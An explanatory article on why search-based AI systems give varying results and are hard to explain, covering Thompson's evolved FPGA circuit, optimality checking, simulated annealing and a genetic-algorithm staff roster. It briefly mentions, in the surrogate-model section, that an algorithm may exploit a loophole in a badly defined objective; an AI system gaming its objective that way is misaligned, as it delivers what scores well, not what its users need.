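# Non-determinism and explainability in AI systems that search complex solution spaces

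## How search algorithms work and why their results vary

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems work by search. A program generates candidate answers to a problem, scores them by some rule and keeps the better ones, because there are far too many possible answers to check one by one. Such systems can produce staff rosters, delivery routes, chess moves, mathematical proofs and computer programs. A search can be *non-deterministic*, meaning that it can give different results on different runs even when the user supplies the same input. It is also often hard to explain why a run ended with a particular answer, or to tell whether it missed a better one. Anyone who has to vouch for such a system, such as an engineer signing off a controller or a manager publishing a roster, needs a way to deal with both problems.

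### Thompson's evolved circuit

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, wanted an electronic circuit that could tell two tones apart by outputting one steady voltage for a 1 kHz square wave and another for a 10 kHz one. He used a genetic algorithm to design it, as he describes in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996). A genetic algorithm is a search method that keeps a population of candidates, breeds new ones from those that score better, and adds small random changes.

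The candidates were settings for a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that a computer can rewire by writing bits into its memory. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, and 1,800 bits set what each cell did and which neighbours it took input from. The *solution space*, the set of all candidate answers that a search could return, therefore held 2^1800 circuits, a number with 542 digits. Thompson provided no clock and no timing components outside the chip, and many people thought it could not work. The task was hard without them because each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while the circuit had to distinguish waves with periods of 0.1 and 1 millisecond, about five orders of magnitude longer.

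The run began with 50 random strings of bits. The apparatus loaded each string onto the real chip and played it ten half-second tones, five at each frequency, in an order reshuffled every time. The *objective function*, the rule for calculating the score that the search tries to improve, was roughly the difference between the average output voltages for the two frequencies. The top scorer passed unchanged into the next generation. To fill the other 49 places, the algorithm picked parents at random, with a bias towards high scorers, and gave each of their offspring an average of 2.7 random bit changes.

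The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts regardless of its input, and scored slightly above zero only because of measurement noise. By generation 220, the best circuit more or less copied its input to its output. By generation 2,800, it had nearly the right behaviour, and the last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100. Thompson stopped at 5,000 generations, after two to three weeks and about 250,000 evaluations, which covered only a tiny fraction of the search space.

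Thompson then froze cells in the winning circuit at constant values to see which ones affected its performance. This left a working core of 32 cells. Some of the cells that he could not freeze without harming performance had no connected path to the output. One cell's function output was not connected to anything, yet freezing the cell severely degraded the circuit. Thompson suggested that such cells acted through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. In his account, the circuit was so strange because human designers split a system into parts and restrict how the parts interact so that they can reason about it, whereas the genetic algorithm judged only the measured behaviour of real silicon and so did not have to produce a circuit that people could understand.

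Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later went back to the circuit to work out how it kept time. Whenever the input went high, every feedback loop settled into a fixed state within about 20 nanoseconds and stayed there for the rest of the pulse, which lasted 50 microseconds (at 10 kHz) or 500 microseconds (at 1 kHz). The output took the correct value within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse ending. So the circuit's final state depended on the pulse's length, even though they could detect no activity during the pulse. They checked the power consumption and internal signals for hidden activity and built a detector for very short glitches, but found nothing. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the behaviour. Their best guess, which they could not confirm, was that a stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged during the pulse.

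Thompson and Layzell did explain much of what happened downstream of that. They could model how the rest of the circuit turned a brief difference in oscillation after the pulse into a clean output. The apparently unconnected cells, they found, mattered because they lay on or beside the route of signals whose delays were critical. They also considered whether the circuit might run well for months and then suddenly misbehave, which the half-second tests during evolution could not have ruled out. The input forces the whole circuit into the same stable logic state on every high half-cycle, so they concluded that such faults were highly unlikely, even though they did not know how the timing worked.

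The circuit depended on the conditions in which it evolved. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C that the population had experienced. When Thompson heated the chip to 43.0°C, the output for the higher tone dropped to zero for a small part of the time, and when he cooled it to 23.5°C, the output for the lower tone failed in the opposite direction. (*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes, overstates this sensitivity by reporting that the circuit worked only at the specific temperature of the laboratory.) Moving the configuration to another region of the chip lowered the best circuit's score by about 7%. A different member of the final population came within 0.1% of perfect in the new region, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The original circuit also did worse on a second, nominally identical chip.

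A circuit evolved on a modern chip showed the same sensitivity as the one from the 1990s. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) had not yet repeated the tone experiment, but they evolved a simpler circuit, a pulse oscillator, on a modern FPGA and copied it to three others of the same model. It gave no output on two of them and ran at a completely different frequency on the third. Unplanned solutions also occur in software. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts, most of them newly documented, of AI systems surprising the people who built them. The systems range from game-playing agents to large language models.

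### Local and global optima

Early in the work, Thompson's search kept ending at circuits that joined the output to the input. Small quirks in the measuring equipment gave these useless circuits a slightly positive score, so he had to recalibrate the objective function to score them at zero. The circuits had been *local optima*, candidates that no small change improves, though better ones may exist elsewhere. A *global optimum* is a candidate that no other in the whole space beats.

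An invented example small enough to check by hand has ten positions in a row, each with a score, where higher is better.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 4 | 1 |

In *hill climbing*, a program looks at the positions immediately to its left and right, moves to the better one if that improves the score, and stops when neither does. From position 1 it moves to 2 and then to 3, where it stops because the score is 7 and both neighbours score lower. Starts at 2, 3 and 4 also end there. From position 5, the left neighbour scores 5 and the right scores 6, so the program goes right and ends at position 7, with a score of 9. Starts from 6 to 10 also end at position 7.

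If the program picks its starting position at random, it misses the best answer with probability 0.4. Running it from five independent random starts and keeping the best result reduces that probability to 0.4^5, or about 1%.

Calculating the 0.4 required the whole table, which nobody has in a real problem. If only one start in a thousand leads to the global optimum and all the others lead to the same inferior peak, five runs will agree on the inferior answer 99.5% of the time, and a hundred runs will do so about 90% of the time. It would take roughly 3,000 starts to have a 95% chance of finding the best answer at least once. Agreement between runs therefore does not prove that they have found the global optimum. Disagreement is more informative in one respect, because if two runs return different scores, the lower one is certainly not the best.

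Whether a solution is a local optimum also depends on how large a change the search can make in one step. If the program could move up to four positions at a time, it would go directly from position 3 to position 7, and position 3 would no longer be a trap. But the program would have to examine more neighbours at every step, and in a space of 2^1800 circuits, a neighbourhood wide enough to remove every trap may be far too large to search.

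If the objective function counts broken rules, as it might for a timetable, a score of zero shows that the result is a global optimum. *Local Search*, a section of an online AI textbook, follows a small scheduling problem in which the search reaches an assignment with one broken rule that no single change improves. The search then passes through two assignments with two broken rules each before finding one with none. If it had stopped at the assignment with one broken rule, the user could not have told from the score whether the rules were impossible to satisfy together or the search had ended too soon.

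### Where the variation comes from

Much of the variation is deliberate. Designers add random choices because a search that only climbs will stop at the nearest peak. *Local Search* describes two common remedies. A random restart discards the current candidate and begins again elsewhere, which suits a space with a few broad peaks. Mixing random steps with improving ones suits a jagged space, where a restart would just land on another small peak and a few random moves are enough to escape one. Practitioners usually can't picture the space well enough to know which kind it is, so they try several methods and see what works. Programs also break ties at random when two changes look equally good, and genetic algorithms select parents and apply mutations at random.

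Timing can change the result even in a search with no deliberate randomness. When several processors share a search, each may use the best score found so far to decide which candidates to skip, so the result can depend on which processor reports first. A time limit can also make the same program return different results from the same starting point. With hill climbing from position 1 in the ten-position example, a machine that has time for two moves returns the position with a score of 7, while a slower or busier machine that has time for only one returns position 2, with a score of 4.

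Rounding is a smaller cause of variation. Because computers round numbers, adding the same figures in a different order can give a slightly different total and change a close decision. On a shared server, the load from other users can change that order. The environment may also change during the search. Thompson's measurements were noisy, his test tones came in a new order each time, and his laboratory warmed and cooled, so the same circuit could score differently on different days. None of this would have appeared in the list of 1,800 bits that a user might reasonably call the input.

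To stop results from varying, most programmers first try a fixed seed. Computers mostly take their random choices from a pseudo-random generator, a procedure that turns a starting number, called the *seed*, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. With everything else fixed, the same seed repeats the run, so an engineer can replay a failure, test a repair against it, or show an auditor how a particular answer arose. A fixed seed makes a run repeatable but doesn't improve its result. If the seed selects position 2 as the starting point, hill climbing returns the 7 on every run and never finds the 9. A fixed seed also controls only the random draws, not which processor finishes first or how warm the chip is.

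A fixed seed makes a run repeatable, but it can hide how much the results vary from seed to seed. To learn how a method behaves, one has to run it under many seeds and look at the spread of results. That spread has to be summarised carefully, because an average can mislead. *Local Search* gives the example of an evaluator who measures average running time and leaves out failed runs. The winner will be a program that makes one random guess and stops, because it is very fast on the rare occasions when it succeeds.

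### How hard it is to check that an answer is the best

Many of the results about checking optimality come from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs, where "nondeterministic" has a different meaning. The dictionary entry *nondeterministic algorithm* (Black, 2020) defines the term as a conceptual algorithm that has more than one step available at certain points and always takes the right one. It involves no randomness, and nobody can build one directly, but researchers use the concept to classify problems. The class NP ("nondeterministic polynomial time") contains the yes-or-no questions that such an algorithm could answer quickly. Equivalently, these are the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that an ordinary computer can check quickly. The class coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has such a proof, and P contains those that an ordinary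 computer can answer quickly. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it.

The standard example is the travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip that visits each city in a set once, given the distances between the cities. Suppose a routing program returns a trip and the user asks whether it is the shortest possible. Producing a shorter trip is enough to prove that it is not. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz (1977), in *On the Complexity of Local Search for the Traveling Salesman Problem*, showed that deciding whether a shorter trip exists is NP-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem in NP. Deciding whether a given trip is the shortest is therefore coNP-complete.

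In a network of *n* towns, some pairs are joined by a road. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz proved that deciding whether the network contains a closed loop of roads that visits every town once is NP-complete, even when we already know a path along the roads that visits every town once but whose two ends have no road joining them. The distance between two towns can be set to 1 if a road joins them and 2 if not. Joining the ends of the known path then gives a round trip of length *n* + 1, made of *n* − 1 roads and one gap. A shorter trip must have length *n* and use only roads, so it exists exactly when the loop exists. A fast method for checking whether a trip is the shortest would therefore also be a fast method for deciding whether the loop exists.

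The result is harsher when the gaps are longer. With 100 towns and a distance of 102 across each gap, the known trip has length 201 and is either the shortest possible or about twice as long as the shortest. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz used this construction to show that, unless P equals NP, no local search with fast individual steps can be guaranteed to end within any fixed percentage of the shortest trip. In *Some Examples of Difficult Traveling Salesman Problems*, Papadimitriou and Steiglitz (1978) later constructed difficult instances with exactly one optimal trip.

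For someone using a routing program, this means that no fast, general test will confirm that a route is the shortest. It also means that there is no guaranteed limit on how much longer a good-looking route from a local search is than the shortest one, unless the problem has some helpful structure. It often does. If going directly between two cities is never longer than going through a third, fast methods can guarantee a trip at most 50% longer than the shortest, as Papadimitriou and Steiglitz point out. The negative results also concern only the worst case. In 1954 George Dantzig and two colleagues computed a tour through 49 cities in the United States and proved that it was the shortest. Others have since done the same for much larger instances. If P and NP differ, however, no method can do this quickly for every instance.

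Even recognising a local optimum can be hard. It is easy in the ten-position example, where each position has at most two neighbours, but in problems with continuous variables a point has infinitely many. This causes no difficulty if the objective function is *convex*, shaped like a single bowl, because any local minimum is then also a global minimum. (These problems are usually stated in terms of minimising.) Without convexity, difficulty arises even in surprisingly simple problems. In *Some NP-complete problems in quadratic and nonlinear programming*, Murty and Kabadi (1987) considered problems whose objective contains only squares and products of pairs of variables, under simple constraints. They showed that deciding whether a given point is *not* a local minimum can be NP-complete.

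Checking whether a point is a local minimum can be hard, as Ahmadi and Zhang (2020) explain in *On the Complexity of Finding a Local Minimizer of a Quadratic Function*, where they also credit Panos Pardalos and Georg Schnitger with a hardness result of this kind from 1988. If every variable in such an objective must be zero or above, the all-zero point is a local minimum exactly when no combination of non-negative values makes the objective negative. With two variables, as in 2*xy* − 2*y*², this is easy to check, because when *x* is zero the value falls below zero as soon as *y* rises. With hundreds of variables, the only downhill direction may be a particular mixture of many of them, and no known method finds it quickly in every case. Ahmadi and Zhang add that looking for another point that is easier to confirm does not avoid the difficulty, because unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm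 can always find a local minimum of such a problem, even when the variables have bounded ranges and a minimum certainly exists.

When optimisation software reports "local optimum found", it has usually checked that the slope and perhaps the curvature at the final point meet certain conditions. Every local minimum in the interior of the space meets these conditions, but so do some points that are not local minima. Users therefore need to know what the software tested to interpret the message.

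One well-known search method, *simulated annealing*, has a proof that it reaches the global optimum. It is named after the slow cooling of metal. At each step it proposes a random change. It always accepts a change that doesn't worsen the score, and it accepts one that worsens the score by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/*T*), where *T* is a "temperature" that the program lowers as it goes. It accepts a worsening of 1 about 90% of the time at *T* = 10, 37% at *T* = 1, and about 0.005% at *T* = 0.1. The search therefore wanders freely at first but by the end rarely accepts a change that worsens the score.

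Bruce Hajek proved in 1988 exactly how slowly simulated annealing must cool to converge on a global optimum. The required rate depends on *d*, the largest loss of score that the search must accept to escape any local optimum that is not global. When the temperature at step *k* is *c*/ln(*k* + 1), the probability of being at a global optimum tends to 1 as *k* increases if and only if *c* is at least *d*.

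In the ten-position example, the only trap is the 7 at position 3. To get from there to the 9, the search must pass through the 3 at position 5, a loss of 4, so *d* = 4. Cooling at the permitted rate brings the temperature to 0.5 after about 3,000 steps and to 0.25 after nearly 9 million. A typical practical schedule, which *Local Search* gives as an illustration, starts at 10 and multiplies the temperature by 0.99 at each step. This reaches 0.07 in 500 steps. Although an exhaustive search of this space needs only ten evaluations, Hajek's schedule would need more than 10^24 steps to reach the same temperature.

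Practical annealing runs are therefore nearly always much too fast for the convergence theorem to apply. They often still give excellent answers, but a supplier who cites the theorem as a reason to trust a run of a few minutes is relying on a result about a far slower procedure. Even for that procedure, the theorem guarantees convergence only in the limit and doesn't give a time at which a user could stop and know that the run had found the best solution.

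### What one can verify, and what one can explain

*Verification* means establishing that a system or its output meets its stated requirements. With a search, it matters exactly what was verified. Suppose the hill-climbing program described earlier starts at position 2 and is required to find a score of at least 6. It returns position 3, which scores 7. An inspector who reads the code can confirm that the program is correct, because it moves to the better neighbour and stops when there is none. Anyone can look up the score and confirm that the answer meets the requirement. Neither check shows whether the answer is optimal, and in this example it is not.

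A faulty program may still return a good answer, and if the answer is easy to check, the fault may not matter on that occasion. Much therefore depends on whether checking an answer takes less computation than finding it. For some problems, a search can produce a *certificate* with its answer, a record that lets a simpler program check the answer without relying on the search being correct.

*Assurance* is a broader concept. It means confidence, justified by evidence and argument, that a system is fit for a stated use. In the laboratory, Thompson's circuit met its requirement to separate two tones on one corner of one chip at about the temperature of the experiment. A manufacturer that wanted to put the circuit into thousands of products would have needed evidence that it worked on other chips and in other climates, and the existing evidence on both points was unfavorable.

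There are also two kinds of explanation. An *explanation of the process* is an account of how a run reached its answer, and the *search trajectory* is the sequence of candidates the run examined on the way. The full account for the hill-climbing run is that the program started at position 2, moved to position 3 because its score of 7 beats both 4 and 2, and stopped because the neighbours of position 3 score only 4 and 5. This account is accurate, but it is not a reason to prefer position 3 to position 7, which the run never examined. An *explanation of the solution* is an account of what makes the answer better than its alternatives, and giving one requires knowing something about those alternatives.

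The gap is wider with Thompson's circuit. A complete log of the 250,000 evaluations would account for every selection the algorithm made, but a reader could finish it without knowing how the circuit measures the length of a pulse. The log would still have been worth keeping. Thompson and Layzell traced the run back to the first ancestor that responded to frequency and found that after each pulse its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate parent always oscillated at the lower rate. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams and differed in details such as where a cell took an input it did not use. The mutation had not changed the feedback loops, which counted against one of the few theories Thompson and Layzell had, that very short pulses were circulating in those loops.

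## A staff roster produced by a genetic algorithm

In *Explaining a staff rostering problem by mining trajectory variance structures*, Fyvie, McCall and colleagues (2023) used a genetic algorithm to decide which days 141 people would work over three months. They then searched the record of the algorithm's runs for the people whose assignments mattered most. The problem closely follows one at the telecommunications company BT, but uses synthetic data instead of real workers' rosters, according to Fyvie's (2024) thesis, *Explainability of non-deterministic solvers*.

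### The rostering problem

Each person follows a pattern of working days and days off that lasts a few weeks and then repeats. There are 100 patterns, all with two consecutive days off each week, and each person is eligible for between one and five of them. For each person, the search chooses a pattern and a starting week within it, and stores the choice as a single number. For example, 33 for person 2 means pattern 7 starting at week 3. A candidate roster is a list of 141 such numbers, one per person. Each person has at least 12 possible values, so the solution space contains at least 12^141 rosters, or about 10^152.

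The objective function measures how much staffing on each day of the week varies from week to week, and lower values are better. If the number of people at work on Mondays varies between 80 and 100 over the twelve weeks, the relative range is 20/100 = 0.2, and Mondays add 0.2² = 0.04 to the total. Saturdays and Sundays have a weight of 10, so Saturdays that vary between 16 and 20 people have the same relative range but add 0.4. The total also rises by 0.01 for each person whose new assignment means working two Saturdays in a row. Anyone may move to a different week of their current pattern, but at most 20% of the staff (28 people) may move to a new pattern.

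A manager should read this definition before asking for any explanation of a roster, because the cost measures how steady attendance is, not whether enough people attend. If the patterns allowed it, a roster with five people at work every day could score a perfect zero.

The roster in force at the start had a cost of 13.87, of which 0.79 came from 79 people working consecutive Saturdays. Over 100 runs, Fyvie and colleagues reduced the cost to an average of about 0.7, with about 52 people still working consecutive Saturdays and accounting for 0.52 of it. The Saturday penalty therefore rose from about 6% of the cost to roughly three-quarters, and by the end many of the search's choices between rosters must have depended on it.

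### How the genetic algorithm works

The algorithm keeps a *population* of 20 rosters. Most genetic algorithms begin with random candidates, but this one begins with 20 copies of the current roster, because the aim was to improve it without disrupting the staff too much. Each generation goes through the same steps.

In the *selection* step, the algorithm draws two rosters at random, and the one with the lower cost becomes a parent. A mediocre roster can still become a parent if it is drawn against a worse one, which helps keep some variety in the population.

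*Crossover* combines two parent rosters into a child. In its simplest form, the child takes each person's assignment from one parent or the other. Fyvie and colleagues used a variant that produces numbers close to those of the parents. As long as all 20 rosters are identical, crossover changes nothing, so the first differences come from mutation.

*Mutation* randomly changes some of the numbers. The setting used here allows fairly large changes but favours small ones. Neighbouring numbers often stand for neighbouring weeks of the same pattern, so many mutations just shift a person's starting week.

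The children then compete with their parents for the 20 places in the next generation. The run stops after a fixed number of generations, so stopping is no evidence that it has found the best roster. The published settings specify 100 generations, but the results cover 500, so a run examines between 2,000 and 10,000 rosters.

Much of the result is still easy to verify. A short program can check that everyone has an eligible pattern, count the people who changed pattern and recalculate the cost, without using the genetic algorithm. It could also try every change to a single person's assignment. Each person has 12 to 60 options, so this would mean checking between 1,551 and 8,319 rosters, about as many as one run of the algorithm examines. If any permitted change lowered the cost, the roster would not even be a local optimum.

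### Why a full record does not explain a roster

Suppose person 2 asks why they have pattern 7 starting at week 3. The complete log of a 500-generation run, which contains 1.41 million assignments, includes the answer. For example, it might show that in generation 61 a random draw changed person 2's number from 32 to 33, the roster containing the change won a tournament, and its descendants took over the population. This correctly explains the process but gives person 2 no reason why week 3 is better than week 2, and there may be no such reason.

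The algorithm selects whole rosters, so there may be no reason for an individual assignment. Suppose a child roster differs from its parent in two assignments. The change for person A lowers the cost by 2, and the change for person B raises it by 0.5. The child is better by 1.5, so it survives, and B's worse assignment spreads along with A's better one. The log then shows B's new assignment in a long line of winning rosters. Later mutations may correct it, but the run may end first. Assignments that don't affect the cost can persist in the same way.

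Fyvie, McCall and Christie (2021), in *Non-deterministic solvers and explainable AI through trajectory mining*, attribute the difficulty mainly to a lack of expertise. In their example, a company representative has to tell a customer why a delivery schedule puts the customer's site last. Each run may produce a slightly different schedule, and the customer doesn't know how the algorithm works. They suggest extracting statistics from the run and turning them into plain sentences. But even a customer who knew all about genetic algorithms would still have the same problem, because the history of a run contains no comparison between delivering to the site last and delivering to it third.

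A manager probably also wants to know which people the quality of the roster depends on, who could move without doing much harm, and whether another run would have given much the same result. Researchers have tried to extract some of this information from the search itself.

### Mining the search trajectory

*Trajectory mining* looks for statistical structure in the candidates that a search examined. Its main tool, principal component analysis (PCA), treats each roster as a point with 141 coordinates and a run as a cloud of points. PCA finds the straight line along which the points spread out most, then the line at right angles to it that captures the most remaining spread, and so on. Each line, called a component, has a weight for every person. If only two people's assignments changed during a run, and always together, a single component would capture all the variation and only those two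 people would have nonzero weights.

Fyvie, McCall and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining a staff rostering genetic algorithm using sensitivity analysis and trajectory analysis*, tried this on a simpler two-week roster, in which each person's number stood for their first to fifth choice of pattern. They ran the algorithm 100 times from random populations, with 10 rosters in each of 50 generations. Three components captured 45.86% of the variation. They then divided each run into four stages, each with about a quarter of the total improvement, and ranked the 141 people by how much they contributed to the components at each stage. The first three stages took 7 generations on average, and the last took 29.

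For comparison, they ranked the same people by sensitivity analysis, a regression that estimates how strongly the cost responds to each person's assignment. They scored how similar the rankings were from 0 to 1, with most of the weight on the top ten places. The best score for the top-ten lists fell from 0.574 in the first stage to 0.088 in the last. Two lists of ten people drawn at random from 141 would score about 0.05 on average, so by the end of the run the methods agreed little more than they would by chance.

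Other results were more stable across seeds. On average, person 6's assignment had mostly stopped varying by generation 6, and person 58's only by generation 30. Some people's assignments settled consistently early whatever population the run started from. The people who ranked highest late in the run also tended to have more patterns to choose from. Part of that may be an artefact, because the method multiplies a person's weight by their number, and someone with five options can have a higher number than someone with two.

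In the three-month study, the numbers are only labels for assignments, so 33 is not "more" than 12. Fyvie and colleagues therefore used *multiple correspondence analysis*, which replaces each number with yes-or-no columns, one for each possible assignment, and then works much like PCA. The first component captured only about 7.4% of the variation, and later ones captured much less. The researchers compared the resulting ranking with one from *analysis of variance*, which groups the recorded rosters by a person's assignment and measures how much of the variation in cost lies between the groups.

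They report a similarity of 0.694 between the two rankings, using only the first component and a weighting that covers most of the list. Under this weighting, two random orderings of 141 people would score about 0.33. A weighting that favors the top ten gives much better evidence of agreement. The score was 0.664, and random orderings would score only about 0.07. Four people (121, 65, 1 and 60) were in the top ten of both rankings. Chance alone would produce an overlap of four or more about 0.2% of the time.

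Both rankings come from the same recorded runs, so what they have in common may not be what a manager needs. As a run goes on, the cost falls and assignments settle, so a person whose assignment changed early and then stayed the same will be associated with low cost even if the change did nothing. Three people (21, 137 and 69) were in the bottom ten of both rankings, and Fyvie and colleagues suggest that such people could change roster with little effect. Moving one of these people and recalculating the cost would test this, but the researchers don't report doing so.

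Trajectory mining mainly explains the search process, since it identifies the people whose assignments changed as the search progressed. The comparison with cost brings it closer to explaining the solution. The rankings are averages over 100 runs, so changing one seed should hardly affect them, but they describe what the algorithm tends to do and may not fit the roster that the manager publishes. The three-month rankings also depend on the starting roster shared by all 100 runs.

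### Surrogate models

A *surrogate* is a fast statistical model that predicts the score the real objective function would give a candidate. Engineers use surrogates when the real function is slow to compute. Singh, Brownlee and Cairns (2022) used one in *Towards Explainable Metaheuristic* to find which variables mattered most in a solution. They trained it on the candidates that a genetic algorithm had evaluated, then changed one variable at a time in the best solution found and recorded how the predicted score changed. A large change means that the variable is important.

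They tested this on four artificial problems in which a solution is a string of 100 bits. The population held 100 strings and the run lasted 100 generations. They compared a surrogate trained on the first generation with one trained on all generations. They report that the surrogate identified key characteristics of the problem as they trained it on successive generations.

Artificial problems are useful because the right explanation is known. One of the four, the one-dimensional checkerboard, gives a point for each pair of neighbouring bits that differ, so a perfect string scores 99. Flipping an end bit of a perfect string loses one point, and flipping any other bit loses two. An accurate surrogate should therefore give the 98 inner bits equal importance and the two end bits half as much.

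This problem has two perfect strings, 0101… and 1010…, and the random seed determines which one a run finds. The importances have the same sizes for both strings but opposite directions, so one run may lead to the explanation that the first bit should be 0, and another to the explanation that it should be 1. Each explanation is correct for its own solution, but a user who saw only one would mistake an arbitrary choice for a requirement.

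Changing one variable at a time explains only how the solution compares with its close neighbours, and only to the extent that the surrogate's predictions are right. For a roster like the one in the three-month study, a manager could make the same changes and calculate the real cost, using the single-change check described earlier. Singh and colleagues mention that such explanations can also help reveal flaws in how the problem was defined. The person who defined it may have left out something important, such as staff preferences, and the algorithm may have exploited the loophole. If the most important variables look odd to someone who knows the workplace, that is a reason to recheck the objective function.

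### Patterns that recur in good rosters

Ranking people one at a time can miss effects that depend on how their schedules combine. Suppose that persons A and B each work every other Saturday. If one works the odd Saturdays and the other the even ones, one of them is always in and the roster's cost is 1.2. If both work the same Saturdays, attendance goes up and down and the cost is 1.6. With all four combinations equally common, the average cost is 1.4 whichever Saturdays A works, and the same is true for B. An analysis of variance that takes each person separately would rate both as irrelevant.

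*Partial-solution mining* looks for combinations like this, which fix a few variables and leave the rest open. The program compares the average score of candidates that contain a combination with the average of those that don't, and keeps the combinations that do well. Giancarlo Catalano and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2024. They also required the combinations to be simple enough for a person to read and "atomic", meaning that they can't be split into smaller ones that work equally well. For the two workers, the result would be two combinations of equal value, which a manager could restate as a rule that A and B should alternate Saturdays so that one of them is always there.

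Trap5, one of the test problems that Singh and colleagues used, shows how much can depend on a combination of values. It divides the string into blocks of five bits. In a typical version, a block of five 1s scores 5 and a block of five 0s scores 4. Starting from all 0s, each added 1 lowers the score by a point, until a block with four 1s scores 0. Single changes therefore lead a search towards the 0s. In a block of five 1s, the partial solution "these five bits are all 1s" shows that all five have to be right together, whereas the ranking shows only that each bit looks equally important.

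This method explains the solution, and of the four it comes nearest to giving a reason that a member of staff could use. The explanation may change with the seed if the good candidates all came from one run, because the final population of a run consists of close relatives, and a combination may be common just because one successful ancestor had it. In the three-month roster problem, at most 28 people may change pattern, so at least 113 of the 141 keep their old one in every permitted roster. A program would find those assignments in good and bad rosters alike. A combination is worth reporting to a manager only if it appears more often in good rosters from many separate runs than in poor ones.

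### Search trajectory networks

A *search trajectory network*, which Gabriela Ochoa, Katherine Malan and Christian Blum introduced in 2021, maps the paths of runs through the solution space. Each node is a place that at least one run visited, and each arrow points to the next place a run reached. Drawing several runs on the same map shows where their paths meet and where they end.

The ten-position hill-climbing example from the previous section is small enough to map in full. One run from each starting position gives ten nodes and eight arrows, which form two separate groups, one ending at position 3 and the other at position 7. The map shows that the result depends on the starting position and that one of the two endings is worse.

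In a space of 10^152 rosters, two runs will hardly ever visit exactly the same one, so the analyst has to group similar rosters into a single node. As the groups get coarser, the runs appear to overlap more, from not at all to completely.

The network explains how the algorithm reached a roster, but it gives no reason to prefer that roster beyond its cost. The map of a single run changes with the seed, so mapping many runs is a good way to show how much the seed matters. If most runs end in the same region, a manager has some evidence that the method is reproducible.

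### "Why am I working on Saturday?"

People who ask why something happened often mean "why this and not that?" A *contrastive explanation* compares what happened with a stated alternative. If someone asks why they are working on a particular Saturday, the manager can add a rule that gives them that day off, run the search again and compare the two rosters' scores.

Some scheduling software already offers part of this. Timefold's *Score analysis*, a page from its scheduling software documentation, describes how a schedule's score can be broken down into the rules that the schedule satisfies or breaks, with the shifts and employees responsible. It lists uses including explaining why the program did not make a particular assignment and checking changes made by hand. This kind of breakdown is quick, but if it scores one change with everything else fixed, it can overstate how much a request would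 lower the score. Giving someone Saturday off may leave a gap that lowers the score by 30 points, while a new search might fill the gap by moving two other people and lower the score by only 3.

Suppose that the first roster cost 100. There are three possible outcomes to consider.

If the new roster costs 98, the first one was not optimal. A single run shows this, because the new roster satisfies all the original rules as well as the extra one, so the first search could have returned it. The correct answer to the question is that the search missed a better roster, and the manager can adopt the new one.

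If the new roster scores 103, the manager might say that giving this person Saturday off would make the roster 3 points worse. That may be false, because a genetic algorithm's results vary from run to run. If the scores have a standard deviation of 3, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 4.2. Even if the request made no difference, about a quarter of such comparisons would show a rise of 3 or more. Running each version 30 times reduces the standard deviation of the difference between their averages to about 0.8, so an average rise of 3 would be hard to attribute to chance.

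The best result from each version matters as well as the average, because the manager will publish the best roster found. The best of the 30 runs may cost 100 both with and without the extra rule, even though the averages differ. The rule has then made good rosters harder to find without making the best known one worse. Both versions need the same number of runs, or the one with more will tend to look better.

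If the new roster costs 100, the two rosters tie. The objective function didn't favour making this person work, and the random draws settled it. It would therefore be untrue to say "the computer worked out that we need you on Saturday", though the tie doesn't show that either roster is optimal. The manager can choose between them on grounds that the objective function leaves out, such as who worked the previous Saturday. If the same ground keeps coming up, it probably belongs in the objective function.

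Ten people may each learn that a roster giving them Saturday off would have scored just as well, but that doesn't mean all ten could have had it off together, because each comparison gives only one of them the day off and lets the other nine fill the gap. A fourth possible outcome is that the search finds no acceptable roster with the extra rule. The manager can't tell from a genetic algorithm's result whether no such roster exists or the search failed to find one.

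A contrastive explanation is about the solution, and with enough runs it holds when the random seed changes, because the manager is comparing two sets of results rather than two single runs that may have been lucky or unlucky. The comparison would be simpler with a solver that can prove its answers optimal. Adding a rule could then never lower the cost, a rise of 3 would be exactly the effect of the request, and the solver might prove that no acceptable roster existed.

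This is realistic for some rosters. Rostering is NP-hard in general, but some versions can be solved in polynomial time, according to the survey *Operational Research* (2023). In *Robust personnel rostering* (2024), a study of how to plan for staff absence, the solver found provably optimal rosters for every instance in which all staff had the same skills, in an average of 0.20 seconds. It also found them for all but one of the instances with a hierarchy of skills, and its roster for the exception was within 0.00135% of the optimum. At that speed, a manager could answer a contrastive question while the person who asked it waited. These results suggest trying an exact solver before developing ways to explain an inexact one. They don't show that a genetic algorithm was the wrong choice at BT, where the problem was different and included squared ratios, which are harder to put into a standard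 solver.

### What practitioners have asked for

*Performance and Explainability Requirements of Evolutionary Algorithms in Real-World Physics-Informed Optimization* (Stegherr, Heider and colleagues, 2026) starts from what specialists said they needed, whereas much of the research on explaining these searches starts from what is possible to compute. It describes five problems: modelling the friction on a robot arm that draws with a pen, placing patches of fibre in a composite material, choosing the shape of a hole in a loaded plate, and two kinds of medical imaging. None involves rosters, and the specialists appear to be co-authors rather than a sample of users, so the results are best read as five detailed cases.

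All five specialists wanted an algorithm that reaches a good solution quickly and offers some form of explanation. Without an explanation, they would choose a conventional method even if it was less efficient. Four wanted an explanation of the results, which could include the influence of each variable and how stable the results were from run to run. Three wanted to know how the search had arrived at its answer. For the robot arm, the solution mattered more than the process. For the composite material, engineers have an intuition about where patches should go, and they need a convincing reason when the algorithm puts one somewhere else. A manager who knows the staff similarly needs a convincing reason when the roster differs from what they would expect.

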